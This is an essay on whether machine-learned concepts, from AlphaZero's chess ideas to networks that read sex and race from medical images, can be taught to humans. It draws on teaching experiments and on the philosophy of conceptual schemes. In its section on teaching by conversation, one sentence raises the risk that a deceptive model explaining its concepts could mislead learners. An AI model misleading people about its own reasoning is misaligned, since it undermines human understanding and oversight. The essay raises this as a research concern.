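Memorising the database was not feasible. Five pieces can be arranged on the board in about 915 million ways. That falls to about 57 million if the two bishops are interchangeable and rotations and mirror images count as one position, and some of those are illegal. Memorising all 57 million at one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take 18 years.

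The database has a very short description, though, because the rules of chess and the two rules above are enough to regenerate all of it. A beginner could understand these rules in an afternoon but wouldn't have time to carry them out. Of the three sources of superhuman play that Schut and colleagues distinguish, the database relies on raw computing power, not knowledge.

An endgame database like Thompson's is probably best seen as a list of answers. An alien concept must be one the machine uses, and a program that looks up a value uses no concept of the endgame. If one expert failed to master the ending in eighteen months, that would show how hard it is to play but wouldn't reveal an alien concept in Thompson's program. A network trained to play the same ending without a database would be a more interesting case, because it would have to generalise.

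People can still find concepts by studying the list. In 2005 the grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that a queen with pawns on the g and h files usually draws against a lone queen when the defending king is well placed. This surprised people who knew the endgame, but it can be put fully into words, and it covers a huge number of entries. For two bishops against a knight, it is still unknown whether there are rules short enough to remember, quick enough to apply and accurate enough to win. The database can check any proposed rule, but a person or another program has to propose it.

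### Sex in a retinal photograph

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which eye doctors can't do. The photograph shows the back of the eye, including its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves. Researchers usually measure the networks' performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a network gives a higher "male" score to a random man's photograph than to a random woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A network trained on about 1.8 million photographs reached 0.97, and the one in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reached 0.93.

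In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network relies on and teach that to people. They trained their own, much weaker network on about 3,300 photographs; its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then made heat maps of the areas that most affected its output and altered photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. Thick tubes resembling blood vessels kept appearing in the "male" versions.

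The team used these pictures only as a source of guesses. They listed 14 measurable ways men's and women's eyes might differ and checked them on 100 new photographs, where nine held up. Five of the nine held up again on another 400. In men, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

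Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images took the lesson. Before and after it, they picked the man's photograph from each of 100 pairs. The lesson took about 15 minutes and had a short illustrated presentation of the features, followed by 50 practice pairs with the right answer highlighted.

| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
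| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and clearly learned something. The AUC measures how often someone would choose correctly between one man's photograph and one woman's, which was the task here, so a score of 65.9% corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. People did about as well as the network used to teach them, or slightly worse, and Delavari and colleagues suggest that they may have learned everything the team had extracted from it. They covered only about a third of the distance from guessing (0.50) to the best network's 0.97, though on different photographs.

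Existing words seem to account for most of what they learned, but perhaps not all. If a feature differs between two groups by d standard deviations and follows a bell curve in each, someone who judges by that feature alone will choose correctly with probability

Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strongest of the five features, the number of branching points, had d = 0.30 in the 400 photographs, which gives 58%. If all five were independent, their combined d would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.55, which gives 65%.

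Three of the features are not independent, because a network of vessels with more branches also has more branching points and a greater total length. Keeping only one of those three, along with the other two features, gives about 62%. The pupils did a little better than that without measuring anything. They may have learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had written down, which would mean that part of the concept can be taught by example but not by description. The test photographs may also have been easier. The experiment had no group that practised with feedback but never heard the descriptions, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

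There is also evidence that the lesson missed a cue. The network with an AUC of 0.93 correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes in an outside test set, but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. None of the five features concerns the fovea. Delavari and colleagues had tested the size of the vessel-free zone around it, but the difference they saw in the first 100 photographs did not appear in the next 400.

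People may be able to put more of the concept into words than anyone taught in those 15 minutes. An earlier team compared about 40 standard retinal measurements between men and women and classified sex with 77.9% accuracy by combining the ones that differed. Delavari and colleagues warn that this team tested all 40 on the same data without correcting for the number of tests. On the other hand, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) argues that heat maps have failed to identify which factors matter, and compares this to professional chess players studying a program's moves without learning the reasons for them.

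The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage, even in learning. This is a problem for a definition of "alien" that depends on experts, because years of looking for disease may not prepare someone to see something else. Delavari and colleagues compare the result to the sexing of day-old chicks, a skill that was thought to require long experience. Once researchers had done the hard part of finding a simple distinguishing feature, they explained it to novices, who quickly matched professionals. People without that explanation could be taught the skill through examples, and one good description made it possible to teach in words.

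### A lesson that failed

Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, had tried something similar with X-rays of the hand. Their network identified the sex of patients aged 5 to 70 with 95.9% accuracy. Two radiologists judged 50 of the X-rays. The one with 15 years' experience got 58% right, and the one still in training got 46%.

The radiologists then studied labelled X-rays, 70 for one and 120 for the other, along with heat maps and the training images most relevant to each case. They discussed what they had seen, found no consistent pattern, and retook the test. The first scored 58% again, and the second scored 42%.

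By the definitions above, this concept was unlearned in 2018. The title goes further and places it beyond human perception, but results from two people are weak evidence for that. With 50 X-rays, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

The radiologists were also taught differently from the people in the retinal study. A heat map shows which part of an image affects the network's output, but not which feature of that part matters. The radiologists could see that the network concentrated on a joint near the wrist in men, but had to guess whether the cue was the joint's width, shape or brightness. Delavari and colleagues began with equally vague pictures, but they turned them into measurements, threw out the ones that failed and taught the rest. The people they taught also practiced with feedback.

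The difference can be described, at least in adults. Yune and colleagues mention an earlier method that reached 91% on digital hand X-rays of people over 18 by measuring eight variables in the bones, relying mainly on men's bones being larger. That method doesn't apply to children, and half of the patients in Yune's dataset were 12 or younger, so their network must have had other cues. But with adults, a radiologist using a ruler and a formula could evidently do much better than one looking at heat maps.

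### Race in an X-ray

The strongest candidate for an alien concept in medicine concerns race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks' AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

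The team then tried to find the cue. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, where bone would be, left the AUC at about 0.95. The networks also succeeded on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine, which makes it less likely that the cue was a difference in how hospitals take their X-rays.

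The team next degraded the images. The networks still performed well when a filter kept only fine texture, though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the pictures as X-rays. Covering any one square of a three-by-three grid also made little difference, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the networks' performance.

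A network could do this by adding up thousands of cues that are each too weak for a person to notice. The combination would be alien in practice, even though each cue could be put into words. Suppose a cue differs between two groups by a twentieth of a standard deviation. By the formula used for the retina, someone relying on it would be right 51.4% of the time, and would need about 10,000 pairs of X-rays to have a good chance of discovering that it worked. At ten seconds a pair, that is 27 hours. But 2,000 independent cues of this size would together give an AUC of 0.94. A person who learned them one at a time would need about 27 years of full-time work, and would then have to add them up by eye.

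The result with single squares is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A ninth of 2,000 independent cues would give an AUC of only 0.70, but single squares came close to the AUC of the full image. Most of the information must therefore be repeated across the X-ray. The model could be using something simpler, such as one subtle property of the whole image that nobody has named, and people might be able to learn to see it.

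Gichoya and colleagues say radiologists widely believe the task is almost impossible, but their main results don't include a test of radiologists. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported one in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race.

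The network in that study had learned from X-rays and their written reports, without race labels. The team kept the network fixed and fitted a weighted sum of its activations, much as the probing study did with AlphaZero. This probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

The radiologists' result confirms that experts can't do the task without being taught. Ophthalmologists also couldn't do their task with retinal photographs until they had a 15-minute lesson. Yang and colleagues gave their radiologists no training or previous exposure to the task because they wanted to measure what experts see unaided. Since these experts did not try to learn the concept, the result doesn't show that experts can't learn it. A fair attempt would look like the retinal study, with thousands of practice pairs, immediate feedback, and perhaps images filtered to exaggerate whatever the networks respond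 to.

The same goes for other associations that networks have found in medical images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) mentions networks that use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel, and observes that deep learning captures such associations in a form that works on new data. Machines can use that form, but putting the associations into one that people can use is separate work that researchers often don't attempt.

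### Teaching by conversation

The content of all these lessons was fixed. Grandmasters saw the same AlphaZero lines whatever they had misunderstood, and learners can't ask a heat map for clarification. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models teach their own concepts in conversation. The paper is by researchers at Google DeepMind, including Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study.

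The model would keep track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, and use this to choose what to explain next. The proposal borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. In its chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then designs puzzles for that weakness, explains the new concept in small steps and answers the player's questions.

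The proposal tests learners by how well they predict the machine's answers on new examples. If nobody can obtain those answers directly, it instead measures the learners' performance on a task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating rises.

For the AlphaZero concepts, the concept vector determines which positions count as prototypes, so researchers could obtain the correct answers. A grandmaster could look at 40 new positions, half of them prototypes, and say which ones involve the concept. Someone guessing would get 26 or more right only 4% of the time. Judging a position should take less time than choosing a move and writing the reasons, so each concept could have many more than four test items. This test would also avoid marking a player wrong for choosing an equally good move.

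A player who can recognise a concept may still be unable to use it. For example, they might learn to spot the positions where AlphaZero manoeuvres across the whole board but not know which manoeuvre to choose.

A language model explaining its own concept may teach the nearest human concept instead. Suppose a familiar idea agrees with the machine's concept in 90% of positions. A learner who knows only the familiar idea will score 90% on a random test and appear to have learned something new, but will get every answer wrong in the 10% of positions where the two disagree. A good test would concentrate on those positions and compare scores before and after the lesson, which would show whether the learner had picked up any of the unfamiliar part.

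The researchers acknowledge other difficulties. Models often don't know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. Controlled comparisons are hard because each conversation goes differently, and the method can't be fully evaluated without people because the learner's replies are part of it. A deceptive model could also mislead the learner, so the researchers recommend examining a model's internals instead when safety depends on the answer.

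The proposal gives only hypothetical examples of teaching and includes no trial with human learners. The closest evidence is discouraging. In the fault-finding experiment, people who read explanations written by language models did no better than people who learned from examples alone. However, those explanations were fixed texts that could not be adjusted when a reader was confused.

### New words for machine concepts

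Some concepts may be hard to explain because every available word already means something slightly different. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* treats understanding AI as a problem of communication between humans and machines, which have different concepts, and proposes new words to solve it. People would use these words both to understand machine concepts and to name precise human concepts that they want machines to follow.

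A useful new word needs the right level of detail. A name for a single chess position is too specific to be used again, and "good move" is too general to convey much information.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on a language model with two new words. One let them control the length of the model's answers, and the other made them more varied. Length and variety are human concepts, so these experiments show people using new words to direct a machine, not learning a concept that only the machine had. The 2025 proposal comes closer with its example of a word such as "machine good" for a model's own notion of a good answer, which a person and the model could then discuss.

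A name like "Concept 37" means nothing to someone who hasn't seen examples of the concept. Once they have, the name lets them group those examples, ask whether a new position belongs with them, and pass the idea on. Chess players have long used words this way. When one of the grandmasters called Black's pawn on h6 a "hook", any player who knew the word would have understood White's plan at once. Someone presumably had to learn the idea from games before the word existed, but teachers could then explain it to the next generation in a sentence.

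The players in the grandmaster test did not get even this much help, because nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. It would be easy to put the same made-up word above the four puzzles for each concept. If players then learned concepts that they had failed to learn from unlabelled puzzles, their difficulty would have been in sorting the examples, not in understanding the concepts.

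## Whether a concept no human could learn is a concept at all

Failed attempts to teach a concept, however many, cannot prove that no human could learn it. Anyone who believes such concepts exist needs an argument, and so does anyone who thinks the idea makes no sense. The best-known argument against them is in Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974).

### Davidson on languages we could not translate

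Davidson was attacking the view that different cultures or periods might have concepts so unlike one another that neither side could state what the other believes. The argument has roughly seven steps:

1. Anyone who has a scheme of concepts has a language. If we can translate one language into another, their speakers share a scheme.
2. A scheme wholly different from ours would therefore belong to speakers whose language we could not translate.
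3. To recognise something as a language without translating it, we would need some other sign that it is one. Philosophers have usually suggested that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
4. Organising requires a collection of separate things, and we could pick those out only with concepts much like our own.
5. Sentences that fit all the evidence there could ever be are simply true. The sign of a different scheme would then be that its sentences are "largely true but not translatable".
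6. We do not understand truth in a language independently of translation.
7. So we could never have grounds for calling something a language, or a scheme of concepts, if we could not translate it.

Davidson illustrates the fourth step with a closet. A person can organise the shoes and shirts inside it, but would not know how to organise the closet itself.

The sixth step carries most of the weight. It relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield a statement of this kind for every sentence:

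"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German sentence into English. Davidson thinks this captures our best understanding of truth, so we can't ask whether a foreign set of sentences is true without relying on translation.

This step is open to doubt. Tarski's condition specifies what a theory of truth looks like for a language we can translate, and it doesn't follow that a language we can't translate contains no truths. In chess, we can recognise success without understanding it, because AlphaZero wins its games whether or not anyone can explain its moves. That gives us some reason to trust its evaluations before we have put any of them into words. Davidson could reply that the wins might come from calculation, and that nothing so far shows that a concept is involved.

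Davidson also considers a possible objection to the argument. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

The AI student in the chess study is in a similar position to the Saturnians, since a concept could pass from AlphaZero to a weaker version of AlphaZero without any human understanding it. But the student's improvement on new positions is evidence, without relying on any report from the student, that something general passed between the two machines, although Davidson might still not call it a concept.

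### From translating to teaching

If Davidson's argument applies to AlphaZero, a test that requires human learners excludes no real concepts, because anything no human could learn is not a concept. But reaching that conclusion from his argument requires two further assumptions, and both are doubtful.

Davidson's argument may not apply to AlphaZero, because he ties concepts closely to language and AlphaZero has no language. On a strict reading, it has no concepts, including the ones that grandmasters might learn. Schut and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a concept as knowledge that can pass to another agent, a definition that doesn't require language.

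The other assumption is that if a human language can express something, some human can learn it. But a list of a concept vector's weights expresses the concept exactly, and a player still can't use it during a game. Davidson may be right that we could state any machine concept in our own language, but there could still be machine concepts that nobody can learn to use.

AlphaZero is also a poor example of a wholly foreign scheme. Probes found many human concepts in its network, so any alien ones are mixed with many shared ones. Davidson discusses partial differences like this separately, using the example of two similar sailing boats, a ketch and a yawl. A ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". He may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If the view is clear and his eyesight is good, the second explanation is more likely.

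Davidson argues that we can interpret someone only if we assume they are right about most things. Some disagreements will remain, but nothing forces us to attribute them to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

AlphaZero will give up material for space, which raises the same difficulty. We could say that it has a different concept of space, or that it has the ordinary concept but gives space more weight. Its moves fit both descriptions. This is a bigger problem for the study than the argument about untranslatable languages, because it affects teachable concepts too. If there is no principled difference between a new concept and a new weight on an old one, it is unclear what a grandmaster who learns to value space more has learned.

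### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) explains that Nagel was rejecting the thesis that everything that exists must be something we could conceive of. This includes anything we might one day learn to conceive of, so the thesis rules out only things that would require a far better mind than ours.

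Nagel's reply begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and can never grasp much of what other people know. Similarly, there could be beings who understand things that we never will. We can't say what those things are, but we can use general ideas such as truth and existence to say that there may be some.

The analogy works best as a check on Davidson's reasoning. Suppose everyone permanently had the mind of a nine-year-old, and one of them managed to follow Davidson's seven steps. That person would find the steps as convincing as we do. But if the person concluded that the idea of truths beyond their language made no sense, we would know this was a mistake. So either the steps are flawed or they prove less than that conclusion.

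Davidson could accept the second option. The conclusion is about what we could have grounds to say, and the nine-year-olds would have no way to identify a particular truth they couldn't state. Their language would also overlap heavily with ours, so the failure of translation would be partial, which Davidson finds easier to make sense of than a total failure. But the nine-year-olds could still suspect that there were truths beyond them, and they would be right. It is hard to see how that suspicion could be correct if it were unintelligible.

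Edward is less impressed by Nagel's reply. Davidson uses the argument from Tarski to justify departing from common sense, and Nagel never addresses that argument. Edward thinks the example of the nine-year-olds only shows why common sense is attractive.

Edward also argues that Davidson and Nagel can both be right, using a chess example. A child who knows the rules watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but however they put it, the child can't follow. In a shorter version, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward adds that the child can follow a checkmate in two moves. The explanation of the four-move checkmate uses only words the child already understands. The child's language can therefore express a truth the child can't grasp, and the same may be true of our language and us.

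This clears Davidson of the charge of making the world depend on our minds, but it makes his argument much less useful for defending the teaching test. It also shows that Nagel's analogy covers two limitations. The child at the chessboard has the necessary concepts but can't hold enough moves in mind. If superior beings exceeded us only in that way, they would have no alien concepts, just as an endgame database has none. The analogy supports alien concepts only if the nine-year-olds also can't acquire certain ideas, such as the mathematician's idea of a limit. That is plausible, but the case for it depends on psychology.

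The word "permanent" also matters in Nagel's example, because an ordinary nine-year-old who fails to understand calculus may understand it at seventeen. We can't stipulate that humanity will never develop further, as Nagel can for the people in his example. When a grandmaster fails to learn one of AlphaZero's concepts, we therefore can't tell whether humans could learn it after further development or never could.

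### Learning a language without translating it

Davidson treats translation as the only way to find out what speakers of another language think. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science whom Davidson criticized, disagreed. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he accepts that with enough effort and imagination, people can understand anything that speakers of another language say. But he says they do this by learning the language, and someone who has learned two languages can't always translate between them. Melogno (2020) dates this distinction between learning and translating to 1983 and reads it as a reply to Davidson and to Hilary Putnam, who had made similar objections.

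Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, gives the example of "the cat sat on the mat". French divides up floor coverings differently from English, so no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where the English one is, although a French speaker can describe any particular cat on any particular mat. French speakers can still learn to use the word "mat".

Kuhn's scientific example is the word "planet", which changed its membership when astronomers put the sun at the centre:

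| | Sun | Moon | Mars | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet for Ptolemy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planet for Copernicus | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two groups overlap, but neither contains the other. Kuhn thinks a language can't add the second category to the first, because terms for kinds of thing can overlap only when one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". A historian who learns both uses becomes bilingual and has to remember which one applies.

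A machine concept could cut across chess vocabulary. For example, AlphaZero might group some of the positions that players call attacks with some that they call defences, and leave out the rest of each. Players could not define this group using those two words, but they might learn to recognise its members from examples. The concept would then be teachable even though learners could not express it in their existing terms.

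Davidson replies that Kuhn describes the old science perfectly well in modern English. Kuhn responds that historians can do so only after teaching their readers the old terms. Both descriptions seem fair, and the two disagree partly about what counts as English. If a language includes every word its speakers could learn, then translating a concept into English only requires teaching it to English speakers. But then the claim that we could translate every scheme of concepts amounts to the claim that we could learn every concept. That claim is the point in dispute, and Tarski's condition does nothing to establish it.

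*Schemes and Rudiments* makes the related objection that Davidson's principle is incompatible with how people acquire languages and how languages evolve. A child learning a first language has nothing to translate it into.

Kuhn doesn't show that people could learn a machine's concepts, though. People invented the concepts in all these examples, so we already know that people can learn them.

Kuhn's account of how students learn Newton's physics is more directly useful for judging the teaching test. Students first need a vocabulary for objects, motion and position. They then learn "force" mainly from examples and almost not at all from definitions. One example is rarely enough, and they often also need cases where the word doesn't apply. For instance, a force acts on a thrown ball and a falling stone, but need not act on something moving in a straight line at constant speed. Students also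 have to learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, because the laws that explain each word contain the others.

The grandmasters had the earlier vocabulary and four examples of each concept, but no contrasting cases, such as similar-looking positions that did not involve the concept. If some of AlphaZero's concepts depend on one another, as force and mass do, a player might be able to learn them together but not separately. A study that picks out concepts one at a time would then make them look harder to learn than they are.

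Learners can also acquire the same term in different ways. One student may treat Newton's second law as part of what "mass" means and the law of gravity as a discovery, while another does the opposite. They'll agree about everything until an observation conflicts with the theory, and then they'll disagree about which law to give up. Similarly, a grandmaster and AlphaZero could choose the same moves in 20 test positions and different moves in an unusual one, so high scores would not prove that they had the same concept.

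### Fodor's puzzle

Kuhn assumes that people can learn concepts they previously had no means of expressing. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that they can't:

1. To learn a concept, a learner forms hypotheses about what it applies to and tests them on examples.
2. The learner has to frame these hypotheses in concepts that they already have.
3. The correct hypothesis must pick out the same things as the concept.
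4. So a learner who reaches the correct hypothesis could already express the concept before learning it.

A grandmaster studying four puzzles might guess that the solution to each is a move that provokes a weak pawn. If that is wrong, the grandmaster might guess that the solution also includes a later sacrifice that exploits the weakness. If this second guess is right, the grandmaster has learned a combination of two familiar ideas. But if AlphaZero's idea is not a combination of ideas the grandmaster already has, the grandmaster can't form the right guess, however many puzzles there are to study.

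Fodor allowed that people can learn combinations of simpler concepts. But he held that most everyday concepts cannot be defined in simpler terms, and so concluded that nearly all of them are innate and that experience only triggers them. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) remark that the view has had few supporters, but that it has been difficult to say exactly what is wrong with the argument. They found the earlier replies inadequate.

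A talk in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) presents a shorter version of the argument that doesn't depend on whether everyday concepts have definitions. To learn the concept C, a person has to consider the hypothesis that C stands for a certain property. Doing so requires thinking about that property, and anyone who can think about it already has the concept.

If Fodor is right, passing the teaching test is evidence that a concept is not radically new. A grandmaster who learns one of AlphaZero's concepts shows that it was either a combination of human ideas or an innate idea that the lesson triggered. Only concepts that people could never learn would be wholly new to us. Fodor's view allows for many such concepts, but a study can't find them among the concepts that people successfully learn.

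This is less damaging to the chess study than it sounds, because Schut and colleagues count new combinations of familiar ideas as machine-only knowledge. Combinations can also be much harder to find than the word suggests. Take five yes-or-no features of a chess position, such as whether White has castled. They can occur in 32 different patterns, and a concept built from them has to include or exclude each pattern. The number of possible concepts is

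2³² = 4,294,967,296

Anyone who understands the five features and the words "and", "or" and "not" can express any of these. But nobody has thought of more than a tiny fraction of them, and the useful ones may take years to find.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science to argue that Fodor's position is mistaken about expressive power, the structure of concepts and what it takes to possess one. It concludes that people do learn new concepts in an important sense. Similarly, an ordinary computer with enough memory can in principle run any program without having every program already installed.

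AlphaZero is an awkward case for Fodor's first step. Its network came to represent many human chess concepts through training that only adjusted its weights to reduce an error, and nothing in that process looks much like a hypothesis framed in older concepts. Fodor could deny that this is learning in the relevant sense, or he could treat every possible setting of the weights as a hypothesis that was available from the start. But on the second view, an untrained network that moves almost at random would already have all of AlphaZero's concepts, and "having" a concept would mean very little.

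### How children learn to count

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's conclusion. Carey (2004) had already argued that people sometimes learn by creating representations more powerful than any they started with. She calls this process bootstrapping, and her main example is how children come to understand whole numbers.

On Carey's account, infants begin with two relevant abilities. They can keep track of up to three or four separate objects, and they can roughly compare larger collections, such as eight dots with sixteen. Neither ability lets them think of exactly seven things. They get there in three stages:

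1. The child memorises the words "one, two, three, four" and so on as a list, much like a nursery rhyme. A two-year-old may recite the list up to ten but grab a handful of toys when an adult asks for two.
2. Over many months, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", by matching each word to a small set of objects.
3. The child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and applies this to the rest of the list.

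After the third stage, "seven" means exactly seven. Before that, the word is only a placeholder, and the child knows its position in the list but little of its meaning. This account is meant to answer Fodor, because the child learns the word before its meaning and so never has to frame a hypothesis that contains the concept of seven.

The main objection is that the third stage brings back Fodor's puzzle. A child who notices that the next word means one more object must already be able to think "next" and "one more", and those two thoughts may contain most of the idea of a whole number. The first few number words also fit more than one rule. A child who knows "one", "two" and "three" could conclude that every further word adds one, or that the numbers start again after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. Something makes children prefer the first rule, and if it is innate, so is an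 important part of the number system.

*On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) is a reply to another critic, the philosopher Georges Rey. Carey grants that children start with a rich supply of concepts but maintains that their later concepts differ radically from the earlier ones. This is reasonable, because being able to think "one more" about two toys is very different from having a rule that works for any number. But it makes the dispute partly about how much of the general rule a child starts with, and therefore how much bootstrapping has to create.

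Other psychologists and philosophers accept parts of Carey's account. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children construct whole numbers this way and considers other ways learning language and symbols might help. As the title suggests, children may be combining concepts they already have. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn concepts that aren't built from old ones, but they think this can also happen without bootstrapping.

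Carey also thinks that we can separate concepts from opinions, which Davidson doubted. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), Carey says psychologists face the challenge of working out which parts of a mental representation fix its meaning and which are only beliefs about what it represents. Nobody has done this for a grandmaster's idea of space, so it is unclear whether learning to value space as AlphaZero does would change the grandmaster's concept or only their judgement.

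If Carey is right, people can learn radically new concepts, but the grandmaster test was badly suited to teaching them. Children take a year or more to understand counting, and they start with a list of words that adults repeat to them constantly. The grandmasters had only an hour and no words to start from. A player who improved that quickly was probably combining familiar ideas, as Fodor would expect, while a player who didn't improve may have needed much more time. Adults can also build new concepts. One of the case studies Carey defends in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011) is the distinction between heat and temperature, which took scientists generations to make.

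## Whether the test excludes alien concepts by construction

If Carey is right that people need months or years to build some concepts, a test that gives grandmasters an hour will miss them. A more serious objection is that the chess study couldn't have found unlearnable knowledge however long the lessons were, because Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. On this view, the grandmasters' success can't show that AlphaZero's knowledge in general is learnable.

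How much the selection matters depends on the filter. Let L be the share of AlphaZero's machine-only concepts that people can learn. If the filter keeps a learnable concept with probability a and an unlearnable one with probability b, then

share learnable among the concepts kept = aL / (aL + b(1 − L))

Suppose people can learn only 10% of AlphaZero's concepts, and the filter keeps 50% of those and 5% of the rest. People could then learn 53% of the concepts that pass the filter, which would make AlphaZero's knowledge look far more accessible than it is. If the filter kept learnable and unlearnable concepts at the same rate, the share would stay at 10% and the filter would introduce no bias.

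### What the student filter favours

The student in the student filter was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, with the same layers and the same number of activations as the teacher. Further self-play turned that checkpoint into the teacher, so the student can in principle learn all of the teacher's concepts, though it may not be able to learn some of them from a small set of prototypes.

Each pass through the prototypes adjusted the student network's weights to bring its preferences a little closer to AlphaZero's, whereas a grandmaster had to guess what four positions had in common. Grandmasters also have firm habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and Schut and colleagues suspect that these habits partly explain why humans play differently from AlphaZero. But grandmasters can calculate, reason about a plan and sometimes learn from a single example.

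The student could easily learn a concept made of thousands of faint cues, like the one that may lie behind the X-ray results, even if a grandmaster had no hope of learning it. So alien concepts can pass the student filter. The filter probably still favours human-learnable concepts a little, because any pupil learns a coherent idea with clear examples more easily than a muddled one. Nobody has measured the size of this bias, and the 97.6% rejection rate can't be used to estimate it because the published accounts don't break down the reasons for rejection.

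### Success as validation

The exclusion happens later, when the study treats success with grandmasters as validation. If a grandmaster learns a concept, that supports the hypothesis that machine-only knowledge exists and that people can learn it. A concept the grandmaster fails to learn doesn't count as evidence for either claim, even if AlphaZero uses it in every game.

Schut and colleagues borrow Vygotsky's idea to suggest that machine-only knowledge may be within these grandmasters' reach if they have help. That is a good reason to choose them as pupils. But the study would have to establish, among other things, whether the knowledge is within their reach before it could support any conclusion about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole.

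The study's two abstracts make different claims about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans can grasp. The 2023 preprint's abstract describes that knowledge as possibly extending past what humans know but "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This more naturally means that all of the knowledge is within our grasp, though it could mean that some of it is. Testing 13 concepts chosen partly for teachability can't support the stronger claim. In the 2025 abstract, Schut and colleagues instead write that the grandmasters' improvement suggests "the concepts are at the frontier of human understanding". This is much easier to defend because it covers only the concepts they taught.

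### Three outcomes and a hundred candidates

Each concept in a test like this has a score before the teaching and a score after it, and there are three main outcomes:

| Before | After | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any | The player already knew the concept |
| Low | High | The concept was new to the player and learnable |
| Low | Low | The vector was noise, the teaching was poor, or the concept is alien |

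An invented example shows how much researchers can learn from the test. Suppose they have 100 candidate concepts, and a candidate passes if a grandmaster scores low before being taught it and high afterwards. Concepts that are both new and learnable pass 60% of the time, while the others pass 5% of the time, by luck.

| Kind of candidate | Number | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
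| Noise | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| New and learnable | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Alien | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 84 |

On average, 16 candidates pass, and 12.5 of them are new. Passing is useful evidence that a concept is new, because 78% of the candidates that pass are new, compared with 30% of all candidates. This evidence would be weaker if priming helped players with ideas they already knew. If familiar concepts passed 20% of the time instead of 5%, only 47% of the candidates that pass would be new.

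The failures are much less informative. High first scores would identify most of the familiar concepts. If they identify all 47.5 that fail, 36.5 candidates with low scores both times remain. Of these, 19 are noise, 8 are learnable concepts that the player happened not to learn, and 9.5 are alien.

Suppose there were no alien concepts and 30 noise vectors instead of 20. Sixteen candidates would still pass, and 36.5 would still score low both times. The same would happen with 30 alien concepts and no noise. The researchers would therefore get the same results whether AlphaZero had no alien concepts or more alien concepts than learnable ones.

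### Concepts that machines learn and experts don't

An AI student can help separate these cases. It should improve on new examples of a real concept, including an alien one, but rarely on new examples of noise. Suppose it learns 80% of the real concepts and appears to learn 5% of the noise. It would then appear to learn about 15 of the 36.5 candidates that scored low both times if ten of the original candidates were alien, but only about 8 if those ten were noise.

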